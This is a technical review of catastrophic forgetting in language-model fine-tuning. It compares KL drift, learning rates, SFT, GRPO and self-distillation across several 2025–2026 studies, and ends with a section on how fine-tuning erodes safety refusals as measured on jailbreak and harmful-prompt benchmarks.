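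This result about the model's internals is interesting, but it is weak evidence against the law. The researchers give no KL values or benchmark scores, so readers can't tell how large either difference was. They define KL on the retention benchmarks, whereas the law uses new-task prompts. They also started reinforcement learning from the SFT model, so the reinforcement-learning model's larger KL may include drift from both stages. Because they located the circuits with chemistry questions, the overlap is more direct evidence about the circuits for the new task than about those for old tasks.

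*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* measures drift and retention in a 0.6-billion-weight model after several kinds of training on school mathematics. Drift is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between the average features of two sets of text, computed from the words in the models' answers. Retention is the average ratio of new to old scores on two other tests.

| Training | Drift (MMD) | Retention |
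|---|---|---|
| Mild SFT | 0.0096 | 1.001 |
| Harsh SFT | 0.0109 | 0.826 |
| Learning from the harsh SFT model, on the student's own samples | 0.0109 | 0.952 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.0110 | 0.990 |
| Learning from the mild SFT model, on the student's own samples | 0.0147 | 0.981 |

Three models drifted by almost exactly the same amount, as measured by word-based MMD, but retained between 83% and 99% of their old scores. The model that drifted furthest retained 98%. Drift by this measure did not predict forgetting. But word-based MMD could miss changes in meaning, and on ParityMNIST some distances between outputs also predicted forgetting much less well than KL did. The study therefore supports only the conclusion that not every measure of drift predicts forgetting.

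In *CRAFT* (2026), forgetting fell as KL rose, with a rank correlation of −0.65 over 11 tasks. The method trains a separate update for each task and then merges it into a shared one, giving less weight to updates that moved the model further. The task with the largest KL, 1.83, got a merge weight of 0.25, and merging its update left performance on earlier tasks unchanged. This doesn't conflict with the law that forgetting rises with KL, because the KL was measured before merging. It shows that a developer can keep forgetting low even after training produces a large KL, by scaling the update down afterwards.

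Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Implicit*, asked whether forgetting under GRPO depends on how much the tasks differ. They trained a 3-billion-weight image-and-text model on eight tasks in sequence, from satellite images to operating a computer screen. To measure how much two tasks differ, they averaged the original model's internal representations of 500 examples from each task and calculated the angle between the two averages. At each stage, they recorded how much the model's accuracy fell on the earlier task most distant from the new one.

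The correlation between distance and forgetting was 0.78 over seven stages (p = 0.037), but it fell to 0.18 (p = 0.735) without one pair, in which training on mathematics badly damaged performance on satellite images. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude only that extreme distances can help identify an ability at particular risk. Their measure also requires examples of the old tasks and doesn't capture how far the model itself has moved, so it could complement KL but can't be used to test the law.

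### Predictor or cause?

Shenfeld and colleagues write that the shift in the model's distribution determines how much it forgets. This is a stronger claim than prediction, because a quantity can predict forgetting without causing it. Supporting it would require changing the shift deliberately, keeping other things equal and seeing whether forgetting changes too.

The oracle labels come closest to a test that changes only the target distribution. The network, the images and the SFT loss were the same as for the arbitrary labels, and training on the oracle labels gave the best trade-off, better even than reinforcement learning. The experiment with labels from a network trained by reinforcement learning did the reverse. It changed the algorithm but kept the target distribution, and retention stayed the same. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that, on this task, forgetting is affected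 by which correct answers the network learns to give, and that reinforcement learning has no protective effect beyond that choice.

The oracle results are weaker evidence that KL is the reason. The oracle labels are the starting network's own predictions with the wrong ones removed, and that network had learned from random labels of the right parity. Oracle training therefore largely repeats the earlier training on more images. This keeps KL low, but it also does little to change the network in any other way.

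The network's design may also tie KL to forgetting unusually closely. The same ten outputs stand for digits in digit images and types of clothing in clothing images. A network that learns to label every digit 0 or 1 learns to avoid the other eight outputs, and if this partly carries over to clothing, it will misclassify most of the categories. KL(start‖trained) is especially sensitive to outputs that the network has stopped using. A language model also shares its outputs between tasks, but it has far more of them, and the context does more to determine which are appropriate.

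One way to test whether KL predicts forgetting would be to train two copies of a network, one to label every even digit 0 and the other to label every even digit 8, with the same labels for odd digits. If the starting network gives 0 and 8 equal probability on each even digit, the two labelings produce the same KL, so any difference in forgetting would have to come from something KL doesn't capture.

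*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* gives a theoretical example of this. In its classifier, a teacher's preference for certain wordings changes the distribution of answers, which raises KL on the new prompts. If those prompts average to zero, the first updates shift the wording preferences only along the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. This causes no errors if the classifier separates the two classes more than twice as strongly as it prefers any wording. The errors on old tasks described earlier come from shifts in other directions, which occur only when the prompts' average is nonzero, so the direction of the change matters as well as its size.

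Shenfeld and colleagues also measured how closely the update at each training step aligned with the direction that would most increase the loss on clothing images. Steps with a larger change in KL aligned more closely with that direction. This link is more specific than one found by comparing finished networks, but it is still a correlation because they did not set the KL of each step.

For models that read images and text, Lou and colleagues' pilot experiment comes closest to manipulating drift directly. Rewarding low-drift answers reduced forgetting, and rewarding high-drift ones increased it. This is good evidence that drift contributes to forgetting, though the old and new prompts were nearly identical. The ablations of GRPO's KL penalty are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues found that removing the penalty usually didn't increase forgetting, but they don't report whether it increased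 KL. If KL hardly changed, the law would predict no change in forgetting either.

Drift and forgetting could also share a cause. A higher learning rate moves the model further in the same number of steps, which could separately raise KL on new prompts and damage old abilities. The ParityMNIST runs covered a more than 300-fold range of learning rates, so some of the fit probably reflects this. Learning rate can't explain the benefit of the oracle labels, because Shenfeld and colleagues tested them over the same range. A shared cause is a more serious possibility in language models, where the fit is looser and the sweeps are smaller. Piskorz and colleagues found that learning rate was the strongest predictor of forgetting in their distillation experiments.

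## Does the on-policy advantage survive careful choice of learning rate?

The on-policy advantage mostly disappears in the experiments that have tested this directly. Two studies from late 2026 varied both the learning rate and the source of the training text, and in both, forgetting depended mostly on the learning rate. GRPO kept a small edge in some comparisons, and self-distillation on the model's own samples tolerated high learning rates better than SFT did. But both studies relied mainly on substitutes for reinforcement learning, so part of the question remains open.

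### Different settings for different methods

With Adam, raising the learning rate tenfold makes each step roughly ten times as long. Most comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning used a higher learning rate for SFT, so its steps were longer.

| Study | SFT rate | Reinforcement learning rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 1e-5 | 1e-6 | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues, Llama 8B (as reconstructed) | 5e-5 | 5e-6 | 10 |
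| Chen and colleagues, Llama 1B (as reconstructed) | 1e-4 | 5e-6 | 20 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 5e-5 | 1e-6 | 50 |
| Shenfeld and colleagues, chemistry | 1e-5 to 9e-5 | 1e-5 to 5e-5 | Ranges overlap |

Lai and colleagues also used much smaller batches for SFT than for GRPO (24 versus 512). If each batch gave one update, SFT made about 21 updates for every GRPO update on the same number of prompts, and each SFT update was about ten times as large. These differences could produce a gap in forgetting even if both methods learned from the same text.

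Chen and colleagues' settings are harder to determine because their paper gives no separate learning rate for GRPO. Joshi and colleagues took the SFT rate for the 8B Llama from the training script that Chen and colleagues released. That rate was 5e-5, ten times the listed one. For GRPO, Joshi and colleagues settled on 5e-6 for both Llama models. If that reconstruction is right, SFT had ten to twenty times GRPO's learning rate.

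When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for Self-SFT, which trains each model on its own answers, the models forgot less but also learned less, even after 10 passes over the data. They concluded that SFT has to trade learning against retention. But they tested only two rates, ten times apart, and did not repeat the test for ordinary SFT, which used answers from a 70B model.

### Less forgetting for the same amount of learning

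A low learning rate would not solve forgetting if it worked only by making the model learn less. One way to check is to train models at different learning rates until they fit the new data equally well, then compare how much they have forgotten.

Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, trained four pretrained models of 1 billion weights each on assistant conversations at a range of learning rates, and tested them on six general benchmarks during training. At any given training loss, the models trained at higher rates scored lower on the benchmarks, and their internal representations had rotated further from those of the original model.

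Rofin and colleagues explain this by how step length affects a single update. Doubling the step roughly doubles the rotation of the model's representations but less than doubles the reduction in loss, so longer steps reach the same loss in fewer updates but change the model more. For example, if a short step lowers the loss by 0.010 and rotates the representations by 1 unit, a step twice as long might lower the loss by 0.015 and rotate them by 2 units. Lowering the loss by 0.030 would then take three short steps, with 3 units of rotation, or two long ones, with 4 units.

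Marek and colleagues found the same pattern when they taught Spanish to their small English models, stopping every run at the same loss. Lower learning rates preserved more English, but below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of updates without protecting English any further. Replaying old text alongside the Spanish let them train quickly at a high rate without losing much English.

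*SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar result for larger models. According to Joshi and colleagues, it found that smaller learning rates can reduce the damage to general abilities while keeping new-task performance comparable. Later experiments on new facts, described below, gave less favorable results for fixed small rates.

### Separating the data source from the learning rate

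None of these experiments varied the source of the training text. Piskorz and colleagues did so in a study published in September 2026, which distilled a strong model into a weak one. The student learns to match the teacher's token probabilities on text written by either the student (on-policy) or the teacher (off-policy). Everything else about the training can stay the same, which is not possible when comparing SFT with reinforcement learning.

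They also varied the direction of the KL divergence in the loss. Many papers use KL(teacher‖student) with text from the teacher and KL(student‖teacher) with text from the student. But a loss that compares the two models' probabilities for every possible token works in either direction on any text, so the researchers could test all four combinations.

The students were copies of Llama-3.2-1B, and each teacher was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers had first trained on the task. The three tasks were medical questions, science questions and a version of Countdown with three numbers. The researchers ran each combination of text source and KL direction three times at each of two learning rates, 1e-5 and 5e-5, with 150 updates per run. They measured forgetting as the fall in the average score on seven other benchmarks.

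Across the four combinations of text source and KL direction, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate and fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Raising the rate therefore lowered the average by at least 9.9 points in every combination, while the combinations differed from each other by at most 2.8 points at the higher rate. At that rate, scores fell most on MMLU-Pro, a coding test, IFEval and a test of emotional understanding. Scores on tests of truthfulness and social bias rose slightly in most runs.

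The low rate did not reduce learning on the new tasks, where students trained with KL(teacher‖student) reached 71% to 73% at either rate and with either source of text. When the researchers tried more rates on Countdown, from 1e-5 to 6e-5, forgetting rose steadily with the rate for both sources. At the same rate, students that learned from the teacher's text usually forgot slightly less than those that learned from their own.

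The researchers also tested text from between the two models and beyond them. They sampled each token from a blend of the student π_S and the teacher π_T:

log π_λ = ½(1 + λ) · log π_S + ½(1 − λ) · log π_T + a constant

Setting λ to 1 gives the student's text, and setting it to −1 gives the teacher's. Values above 1 exaggerate what distinguishes the student from the teacher, and values below −1 exaggerate what distinguishes the teacher from the student. With the Llama student, forgetting changed little across the range. With a Qwen2.5 student at the higher learning rate, text closer to the student's generally caused more forgetting, though each of those results comes from one run. If on-policy text protected prior behavior in this setting, forgetting should have fallen as λ rose.

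The learning rate remained the dominant factor when the researchers estimated the KL from single sampled tokens, and when they stopped clipping large gradients. The same was true in a test on longer mathematics answers, which averaged 622 tokens, compared with 94 to 135 in the main experiments. In that test, the average score on other benchmarks stayed at about 41.4% at the low rate and fell to between 33.7% and 35.9% at the high one. Each condition had only one run, but the gap between the rates is much larger than the gap between sources.

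### Where on-policy text helped

On-policy text did help in the study by Piskorz and colleagues, mostly by improving what the student learned. With KL(student‖teacher) as the loss, the source of the text could determine whether training worked at all. On medical questions at the lower learning rate, students trained on their own text reached 69.3%, compared with 5.7% for those trained on the teacher's text, though the second figure varied a lot between runs.

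The gradients explain why. For each possible next token v, the gradient with respect to the student's logit is

π_S(v) − π_T(v) for KL(teacher‖student)

π_S(v) · [ log(π_S(v)/π_T(v)) − KL(student‖teacher) ] for KL(student‖teacher)

Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the teacher gives one of them a probability of 80% while the student gives it 1%. The gradient on that token is −0.79 with the first loss but only about −0.06 with the second, because the second loss multiplies everything by the student's probability. With the second loss, the student therefore learns slowly from text full of tokens it would rarely write. That loss works well on the student's own text, which mostly contains tokens the student already considers likely.

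On-policy text also helped students with problems harder than those in training. On Countdown puzzles with four numbers instead of three, students trained on their own text did 10–15% better than those trained on the teacher's, with either KL direction. But when the researchers went on to train the same students with reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, some that had learned from the teacher's text finished highest, despite starting near zero. In the test on longer mathematics answers, on-policy text with KL(student‖teacher) gave the best accuracy, again in a single run.

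One experiment tested whether students keep their prior behavior. The researchers told a teacher to reason only in Spanish, trained an English-writing student on science questions, and counted how often the student then answered in Spanish. Nearly all the students switched to Spanish, except those trained on their own text with KL(student‖teacher). When the student has begun a sentence in English, the teacher still gives an English continuation a reasonable probability, so the student can lower this loss without changing language. Benchmark averages would probably miss this change, since a student can lose its old style on the new task while keeping its scores on other tasks. Training on on-policy text can therefore preserve a habit that the benchmarks for forgetting don't measure, although here it did so with only one of the two losses.

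### Retuned SFT against GRPO

Distillation involves no reward, so it can't show how GRPO compares with well-tuned SFT. In November 2026, Joshi and colleagues reran four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with the same training data and evaluation code. They trained the two Llama models on MMLU and IFEval using SFT with the original settings, SFT with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, and GRPO. Each cell in the table shows the gain and then the drop, in points, averaged over three runs.

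| Model and task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

The first row is the case where Chen and colleagues found their largest drop for SFT, 33 points. Retuning eliminated the drop and raised the gain to about GRPO's level. The match is approximate because the GRPO gain varied by almost 4 points between runs, but such a large drop clearly isn't an unavoidable result of training on another model's answers.

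GRPO still has some advantage in the other rows. The 8B model learned IFEval better with GRPO than with retuned SFT and forgot about as much. With GRPO, the 1B model learned more and forgot less when trained on MMLU, but it learned less and forgot less when trained on IFEval. In both 1B comparisons, retuning still closed more than 80% of the gap in forgetting between SFT and GRPO.

In three of the four rows, the retuned models used a fifth of the original learning rate and batches of 16 instead of 128. Two passes over the data therefore contained eight times as many updates, each about a fifth as long. The total length of these updates was about 1.6 times the original, yet they did far less damage, so the improvement didn't come simply from training less. This fits the finding that many short steps disturb a model less than a few long ones. But Joshi and colleagues changed the learning rate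 and batch size together in these runs, so we can't separate their effects.

In their larger sweep, with Qwen2.5-7B, batches of 16 generally gave gains at least as large as bigger batches did, without more forgetting, when the learning rate was too low to cause severe forgetting. At higher rates, the effect of batch size varied from task to task.

The reruns have two other limits. GRPO had only one setting per comparison, so it might also have improved with tuning. Joshi and colleagues also left out Countdown, the task with the most dramatic contrast, where AlpacaEval win rates fell to zero or nearly zero after SFT. They excluded it because the SFT answers that Chen and colleagues released for it contain no reasoning. The missing reasoning suggests another explanation for the contrast, which is that SFT may have taught the models to answer without reasoning first, while GRPO let them keep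 reasoning.

### SFT against self-distillation

Joshi and colleagues compared SFT more thoroughly with SDFT, in which the model learns on its own samples from a teacher, a copy of itself that has seen the answer. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use and questions from the American bar exam. For each task, they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes. For SDFT, they also tried two rates of updating the teacher towards the student. They measured how much performance dropped in nine categories of prior abilities, including code, mathematics and refusals.

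No setting is best for both learning and retention, so the result depends on how the setting is chosen. The researchers' main rule was to maximize the gain in learning minus the drop in retention. A second rule limited the drop and then maximized the gain. They used validation questions to choose settings and separate test questions to report results, except for tool use, which had too few questions to split.

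| Task | Method | Gain and drop, best balance | Gain, drop limited to 2 points | Gain, drop limited to 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 / 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 / 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 / 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 / 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 / 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 / 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

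On chemistry and tool use, the two methods are about equal. Choosing settings by new-task accuracy alone would have hidden this. On chemistry, it would have added 2.2 points to SFT's gain and 7.1 points to its drop. It would also have increased SDFT's drop by 3.2 points on chemistry and by 3.1 points on the bar exam, where SDFT would have learned almost nothing extra.

On the bar exam, SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot about half as much. With forgetting limited to a 3-point drop, it gained more than twice as much as SFT. Much of the difference in forgetting came from mathematics. After the legal training, accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell by about 19 points with SFT and 2 points with SDFT, while IFEval scores fell by about 23 points with both. With Qwen2.5-14B, SDFT again learned more on the legal task and forgot less.

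SFT's difficulty on the legal task may come partly from the small dataset. With 1,501 examples, two passes in batches of 16 give only about 188 updates. SFT's best balance came at a learning rate of 5e-5, higher than on the other two tasks, but a lower rate might work with much longer training. Joshi and colleagues tried a third pass only on chemistry, where it helped a little, but less than raising the rate did. Training for ten or twenty passes over the legal questions at 1e-5 would show whether SFT needs a higher rate on this task or just more updates.

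SDFT also tolerated high learning rates better than SFT. As the rate rose, both methods went from mild forgetting (a drop of more than 2 points) to severe forgetting (more than 12), but the range of rates between those two points was wider for SDFT on all three tasks. At rates above that range, SDFT also lost less than SFT, particularly on tool use and the bar exam. This helps developers who can't test many settings, because a badly chosen rate does less harm. However, SDFT took 1.9 times as much computation to train on average.

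With suitable settings, SFT also preserved earlier skills when the model learned one task after another. When the model trained on chemistry and then tool use, both at a learning rate of 5e-5, the second stage badly damaged the chemistry results. When the researchers changed only the second stage, to a learning rate of 1e-5 and a batch size of 16, the model learned tool use and kept its chemistry and general abilities about as well as with SDFT.

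SFT looks better in these results than in the original study of SDFT, and retuning may not be the only reason. Joshi and colleagues found it hard to reproduce as much forgetting from SFT as Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had reported, even when they chose settings by new-task accuracy alone, and they don't know why.

Tuning for retention means testing old abilities, which takes a lot of compute if every setting must be run on nine benchmarks. But scores on most of the benchmarks rose and fell together, and three of them (MMLU, MATH and a test of refusals) led to the same choice of settings as all nine. The researchers also tried a simple search that starts with the smallest batch size, lowers the learning rate if scores on old abilities drop by more than 2 points, and raises it otherwise. For SFT, the search tried 4 of the 21 settings per task. It found the best setting for chemistry and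 tool use and came within 2.7 points of the best balance on the bar exam. The researchers found no measure that could replace tests of old abilities. Neither the training loss nor the distance the weights had moved distinguished runs with severe forgetting from the others.

### Why the two causes may interact

The learning rate and the source of the text need not be rival explanations. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove a bound that contains both. If L_old is the model's loss on old tasks, then for one update

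L_old(after) − L_old(before) ≤ C₁ · η · √L + C₂ · η² · L

where η is the learning rate, L is the loss on the current batch of new data, and C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the network. When η is small, the first term dominates, so the possible forgetting per step grows with the learning rate times the square root of the loss.

The proof bounds how much one update can change the log-probability of any old answer. In plain gradient descent, the length of the update is the learning rate times the size of the gradient. If the network is smooth enough, a short update changes the log-probability by at most a constant times that length, plus a small term that depends on the length squared. The gradient comes from the difference between the model's probabilities and the target's, and Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to a multiple of the square root of the loss. Multiplying these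 limits together gives the bound.

A model usually has a low loss on its own samples because it gives them a high probability. The loss per token is the logarithm of perplexity. In Wu and colleagues' Python exercises, this loss is about 1.57 on the supplied solutions and 0.15 on the model's own, with square roots of about 1.25 and 0.39. At the same learning rate, the main term of the bound is therefore about 3.3 times as large for the supplied solutions, so the model could train on its own solutions at about 3.3 times the learning rate with the same limit on forgetting per step.

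This would explain why on-policy methods tolerate higher learning rates, and why the source of the text matters less at rates low enough for any text to be safe. It also fits the heavy forgetting that Chen and colleagues saw after Self-SFT at 1e-4. That rate is twenty times the one in the GRPO reruns, which is too large a difference for a threefold advantage from familiar text to offset.

The same reasoning may explain why Piskorz and colleagues found no benefit from on-policy text. In distillation, the loss depends on how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's, not on how probable the text is under the student. At the start of on-policy training, the student gave its own tokens an average probability of about 80%, but the teacher gave them only about 20%, so training still pushed the student toward large changes. SDFT's teacher is a copy of the student, so their predictions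 should differ less. That could be why on-policy training improved tolerance in the SDFT study but not in Piskorz and colleagues' study, though nobody has compared the losses directly.

The timing of forgetting also fits this explanation. The loss is usually highest when training begins, and in the distillation experiments most of the forgetting happened in the first 50 of the 150 updates. Joshi and colleagues also saw severe forgetting begin early, and concluded that stopping training sooner would not prevent it.

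However, Prashant and colleagues do not claim that their upper bound is tight. When a model trains on its own fresh samples with no reward, the average update is zero even though the loss isn't, so forgetting can be far below the bound. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the gradients, so a low loss shortens the steps less, while the learning rate keeps its full effect. This could be another reason the learning rate mattered so much more than the source of the text in the distillation experiments.

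### Slowing down only when the loss is high

Prashant and colleagues used the bound to design a learning-rate schedule called FINCH. It divides a base rate by the square root of a running average of the loss, with the result capped at 5e-5. Training steps therefore start small and grow as the model fits the new data. Reward-SFT does the opposite, since its updates shrink as an answer becomes more likely. FINCH leaves the SFT loss and the training answers unchanged.

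In one test, two models were trained on facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows the models' accuracy on questions about these authors and their average change in score on four general benchmarks.

| Model | Training | New facts (%) | Change on other tests (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 53.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | SFT, fixed small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 |
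| Qwen3-4B | FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before training | 52.8 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT, fixed small rate | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | FINCH | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The small fixed learning rate, which follows the advice of Lin, Wang and colleagues, prevented most of the forgetting but also more than half of the learning on Qwen. Lowering the rate is therefore not always enough, particularly for facts the model could not have known. With FINCH, Qwen learned as much as with ordinary SFT and forgot almost nothing. Across both models and two further tasks (science questions and instructions in Galician), FINCH reduced the total drop in general benchmark scores from 61.9 points to 3.9.

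This is more evidence that training on text the model didn't generate need not cause much forgetting. But the comparison probably makes ordinary SFT look worse than necessary, because Prashant and colleagues chose the SFT checkpoint by new-task accuracy alone. They also didn't test whether FINCH has to respond to the loss. A schedule that starts low and rises over a fixed number of updates might work as well.

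### Reinforcement learning at matched rates

The evidence against an on-policy advantage comes mostly from methods that give the model a target for every token. Reinforcement learning gives only one score per answer, so its updates may be gentler than those in distillation even with the same learning rate and source of text. The student models in the distillation study also had at most 1.5 billion parameters.

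The main evidence that reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT at similar learning rates comes from Shenfeld and colleagues. Their reinforcement learning runs on chemistry used rates of up to 5e-5 and lost little on older benchmarks, whereas in the distillation study a rate of 5e-5 lowered scores by 11 points or more. But Shenfeld and colleagues kept only the models near the best trade-off they found between learning and forgetting, so the comparison could have left out runs at 5e-5 that forgot heavily. Their SFT runs covered an overlapping range of rates and still forgot more. However, Joshi and colleagues got a large gain and a drop of only 1.4 points from SFT on the same kind of chemistry questions, using a rate of 3e-5 and a 7B model instead of a 3B one. The different SFT results might be due to model size, the SFT answers or the choice of benchmarks.

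GRPO can also forget at learning rates that are low for SFT. At 5e-6, it lost about 10 points over Luo and colleagues' series of five tasks.

A direct test would train one model on the same prompts with SFT and GRPO at five or six learning rates each, from about 1e-6 to 1e-4, and compare the drops at equal gains. If GRPO's drop stayed small at rates where SFT's was severe, on-policy sampling or the reward would be providing protection beyond that of a low rate. Running REINFORCE and Iterative-SFT at the same rates would help tell those two apart. The most informative single run might be GRPO on Llama-3.2-1B at 1e-4, because Chen and colleagues list that rate for the model and Joshi and colleagues reran the model only at 5e-6.

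## Do the findings hold for refusals and other safety behavior?

No published experiment seems to show which ingredient of reinforcement learning protects refusals. The ablations and retuned comparisons mostly report average forgetting across several abilities, including safety. Separate safety scores for some models suggest that reinforcement learning on mathematics or code erodes refusals less than some SFT does, but they don't show why. On some tasks in these results, learning from the model's own samples reduced safety more than ordinary SFT did.

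### Safety scores inside the averages

Chen and colleagues used two safety tests. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training. WildGuardTest checks whether a model refuses harmful prompts. In both tests, a separate model, the WildGuard judge, classifies each response, and the researchers compare its classification with the dataset's label. Higher scores are better.

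Chen and colleagues average five scores, including those from these two tests, and report only the drop in the average. A drop of 0.2 points could mean that the scores barely changed, or that both safety scores fell by 5 points while the other three rose by 3. The same uncertainty applies to their ablations of the KL penalty, the advantage and the freshness of the samples, and to the GRPO reruns by Joshi and colleagues.

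However, Joshi and colleagues give separate scores for their comparison of SFT with SDFT. Each cell in the table shows the drop in the average over nine abilities, then in WildJailbreak, then in WildGuardTest. The table uses the settings that best balanced learning and retention.

| Qwen2.5 model | Task | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Chemistry | 1.4 / 3.6 / 2.1 | 3.2 / 8.1 / 4.3 |
| 7B | Tool use | 2.8 / 3.9 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 5.8 / 2.9 |
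| 7B | Bar exam | 9.9 / 10.9 / 12.0 | 5.4 / 9.8 / 6.3 |
| 14B | Chemistry | 1.3 / 7.9 / 2.0 | 3.1 / 13.8 / 4.3 |
| 14B | Tool use | 1.6 / 6.2 / 1.7 | 2.0 / 9.6 / 2.2 |
| 14B | Bar exam | 5.3 / 17.7 / 6.4 | 3.0 / 16.1 / 5.0 |

Both safety scores fell by more than the average in all twelve cases. The 14B model started at only 32.8% on WildJailbreak and lost about half of that after training on the bar exam with either method. The average can understate such losses because gains on other benchmarks offset them. When the 7B model learned chemistry with SFT, for example, its coding score rose by 5.8 points, which helped keep the average drop to 1.4 points.

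SDFT trains on the model's own samples, but when the task was chemistry, its scores fell more than SFT's on both safety tests, at both model sizes. The 7B comparison is fairly clean because both methods used a learning rate of 3e-5 and a batch size of 16. Their WildJailbreak scores differed by 4.5 points, nearly four standard errors on a test of 1,910 prompts. When the task was the bar exam, SDFT kept more safety than SFT. On-policy data therefore doesn't reliably protect safety behavior, at least in self-distillation, which has no task reward.

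Most abilities rose and fell together across the settings that Joshi and colleagues tried. At the highest learning rate, scores on the free-form tests, which include both safety tests, fell by 20 to 49 points, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by 3 to 8. A learning rate low enough to prevent a collapse in mathematics will therefore probably prevent a collapse in refusals too. But a few runs with very large drops can produce a strong correlation by themselves, and the table shows that safety can fall several times as far as the average when forgetting is mild.

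### Refusals after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code

In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check whether an answer is correct. They gave models 1,418 harmful or provocative prompts from five datasets, before and after training. One classifier scored the harmfulness of each response from 0 to 4, and another judged whether the response was harmful.

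On average, reinforcement learning changed the harmfulness score by −0.019 and lowered the share of harmful responses by 3.2 points. SFT raised the score by 0.828 and the share by about 25 points. These averages combine models with very different starting points. Weighting the results on the five datasets by their number of prompts gives the share of harmful responses for each model:

| Starting model | Training | Before (%) | After (%) |
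|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
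| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The average share of harmful responses fell after reinforcement learning only because of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gave harmful responses to most of the prompts before training and so had few refusals to forget. The share rose in the other four cases. For the 32B chat model, it rose by 4.0 points, which is more than three standard errors, so reinforcement learning seems to have slightly weakened this model's refusals. SFT on the same starting model weakened them far more.

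This is weak evidence about the cause, though, because both SFT models were public ones that other groups had trained on different data. They also learned much more than the model trained with reinforcement learning. The 32B model solved 13.3% of the 2024 AIME problems before training, 16.7% after reinforcement learning, and 60.0% and 53.3% after the two kinds of SFT.

Cho and colleagues credit the verifiable reward with preserving safety, but they didn't train a model with any other kind of reward. Their reinforcement learning runs also included a very small KL penalty (β of 0.0001 or 0.001), with no matching run without it. They compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, but on the mathematics model, which already refused few requests. So the study doesn't separate the effects of on-policy sampling, the KL penalty and the reward on safety.

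Another partial test is whether models lose more safety the further they drift from their starting points. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) gave five models safety training with GRPO, then used SFT to teach them school mathematics, varying the learning rate, the number of passes and the use of LoRA. Safety fell as drift increased, and larger models lost less of it. This fits the idea that drift predicts forgetting, though the learning rate could again be causing both.

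### New tasks rarely involve refusals

Training on mathematics affects coding skills and refusals only indirectly, through the weights they share with the new task. Step-by-step reasoning is useful for both mathematics and code, so a mathematics reward may reinforce something that coding needs. Refusals are at a disadvantage because they are almost never correct answers in this training. If a model refuses a harmless mathematics problem, the refusal earns no reward and training makes it less likely.

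The KL penalty is also measured only on the new prompts, so it can miss changes in how the model responds to harmful ones. Removing it from a run on mathematics may therefore change refusals very little, but that result would not rule out a benefit from a penalty measured on harmful prompts.

Cho and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for optimism. They group a model's possible answers to a prompt into types and calculate how the ideal solution to penalized reinforcement learning would change the average safety of its answers:

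change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w], with w = exp(g/β)

Here s is the probability that an answer of a given type is safe, g is the probability that it earns the reward, and the covariance and average are taken over the starting model's answers. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. Safety also doesn't change on a harmful prompt if every answer earns zero reward, because w is then always 1.

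However, the derivation optimizes the answers to each prompt separately, as if a model could change how it solves equations without changing its other replies. Forgetting happens because a neural network uses the same weights for every prompt. The theorem shows that a mathematics reward doesn't favor less safe replies, but training on that reward could still make the model less safe by changing those shared weights.

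How the model learned to refuse may affect how much damage the shared weights do. Sabbaghi and colleagues changed the earlier safety training instead of the later task. Their method, FRPO, replaces the average reward with

−λ · log E[exp(−r/λ)]

which penalizes occasional bad answers heavily. With λ = 0.2, a model that always earns 0.9 scores 0.9. A model that earns 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise 0 has the same average reward but scores only 0.45. After identical SFT on school mathematics, Mistral models that had learned safety with FRPO refused more harmful requests than those that had learned it with GRPO, while their mathematics accuracy was similar (56.2% and 55.5%).

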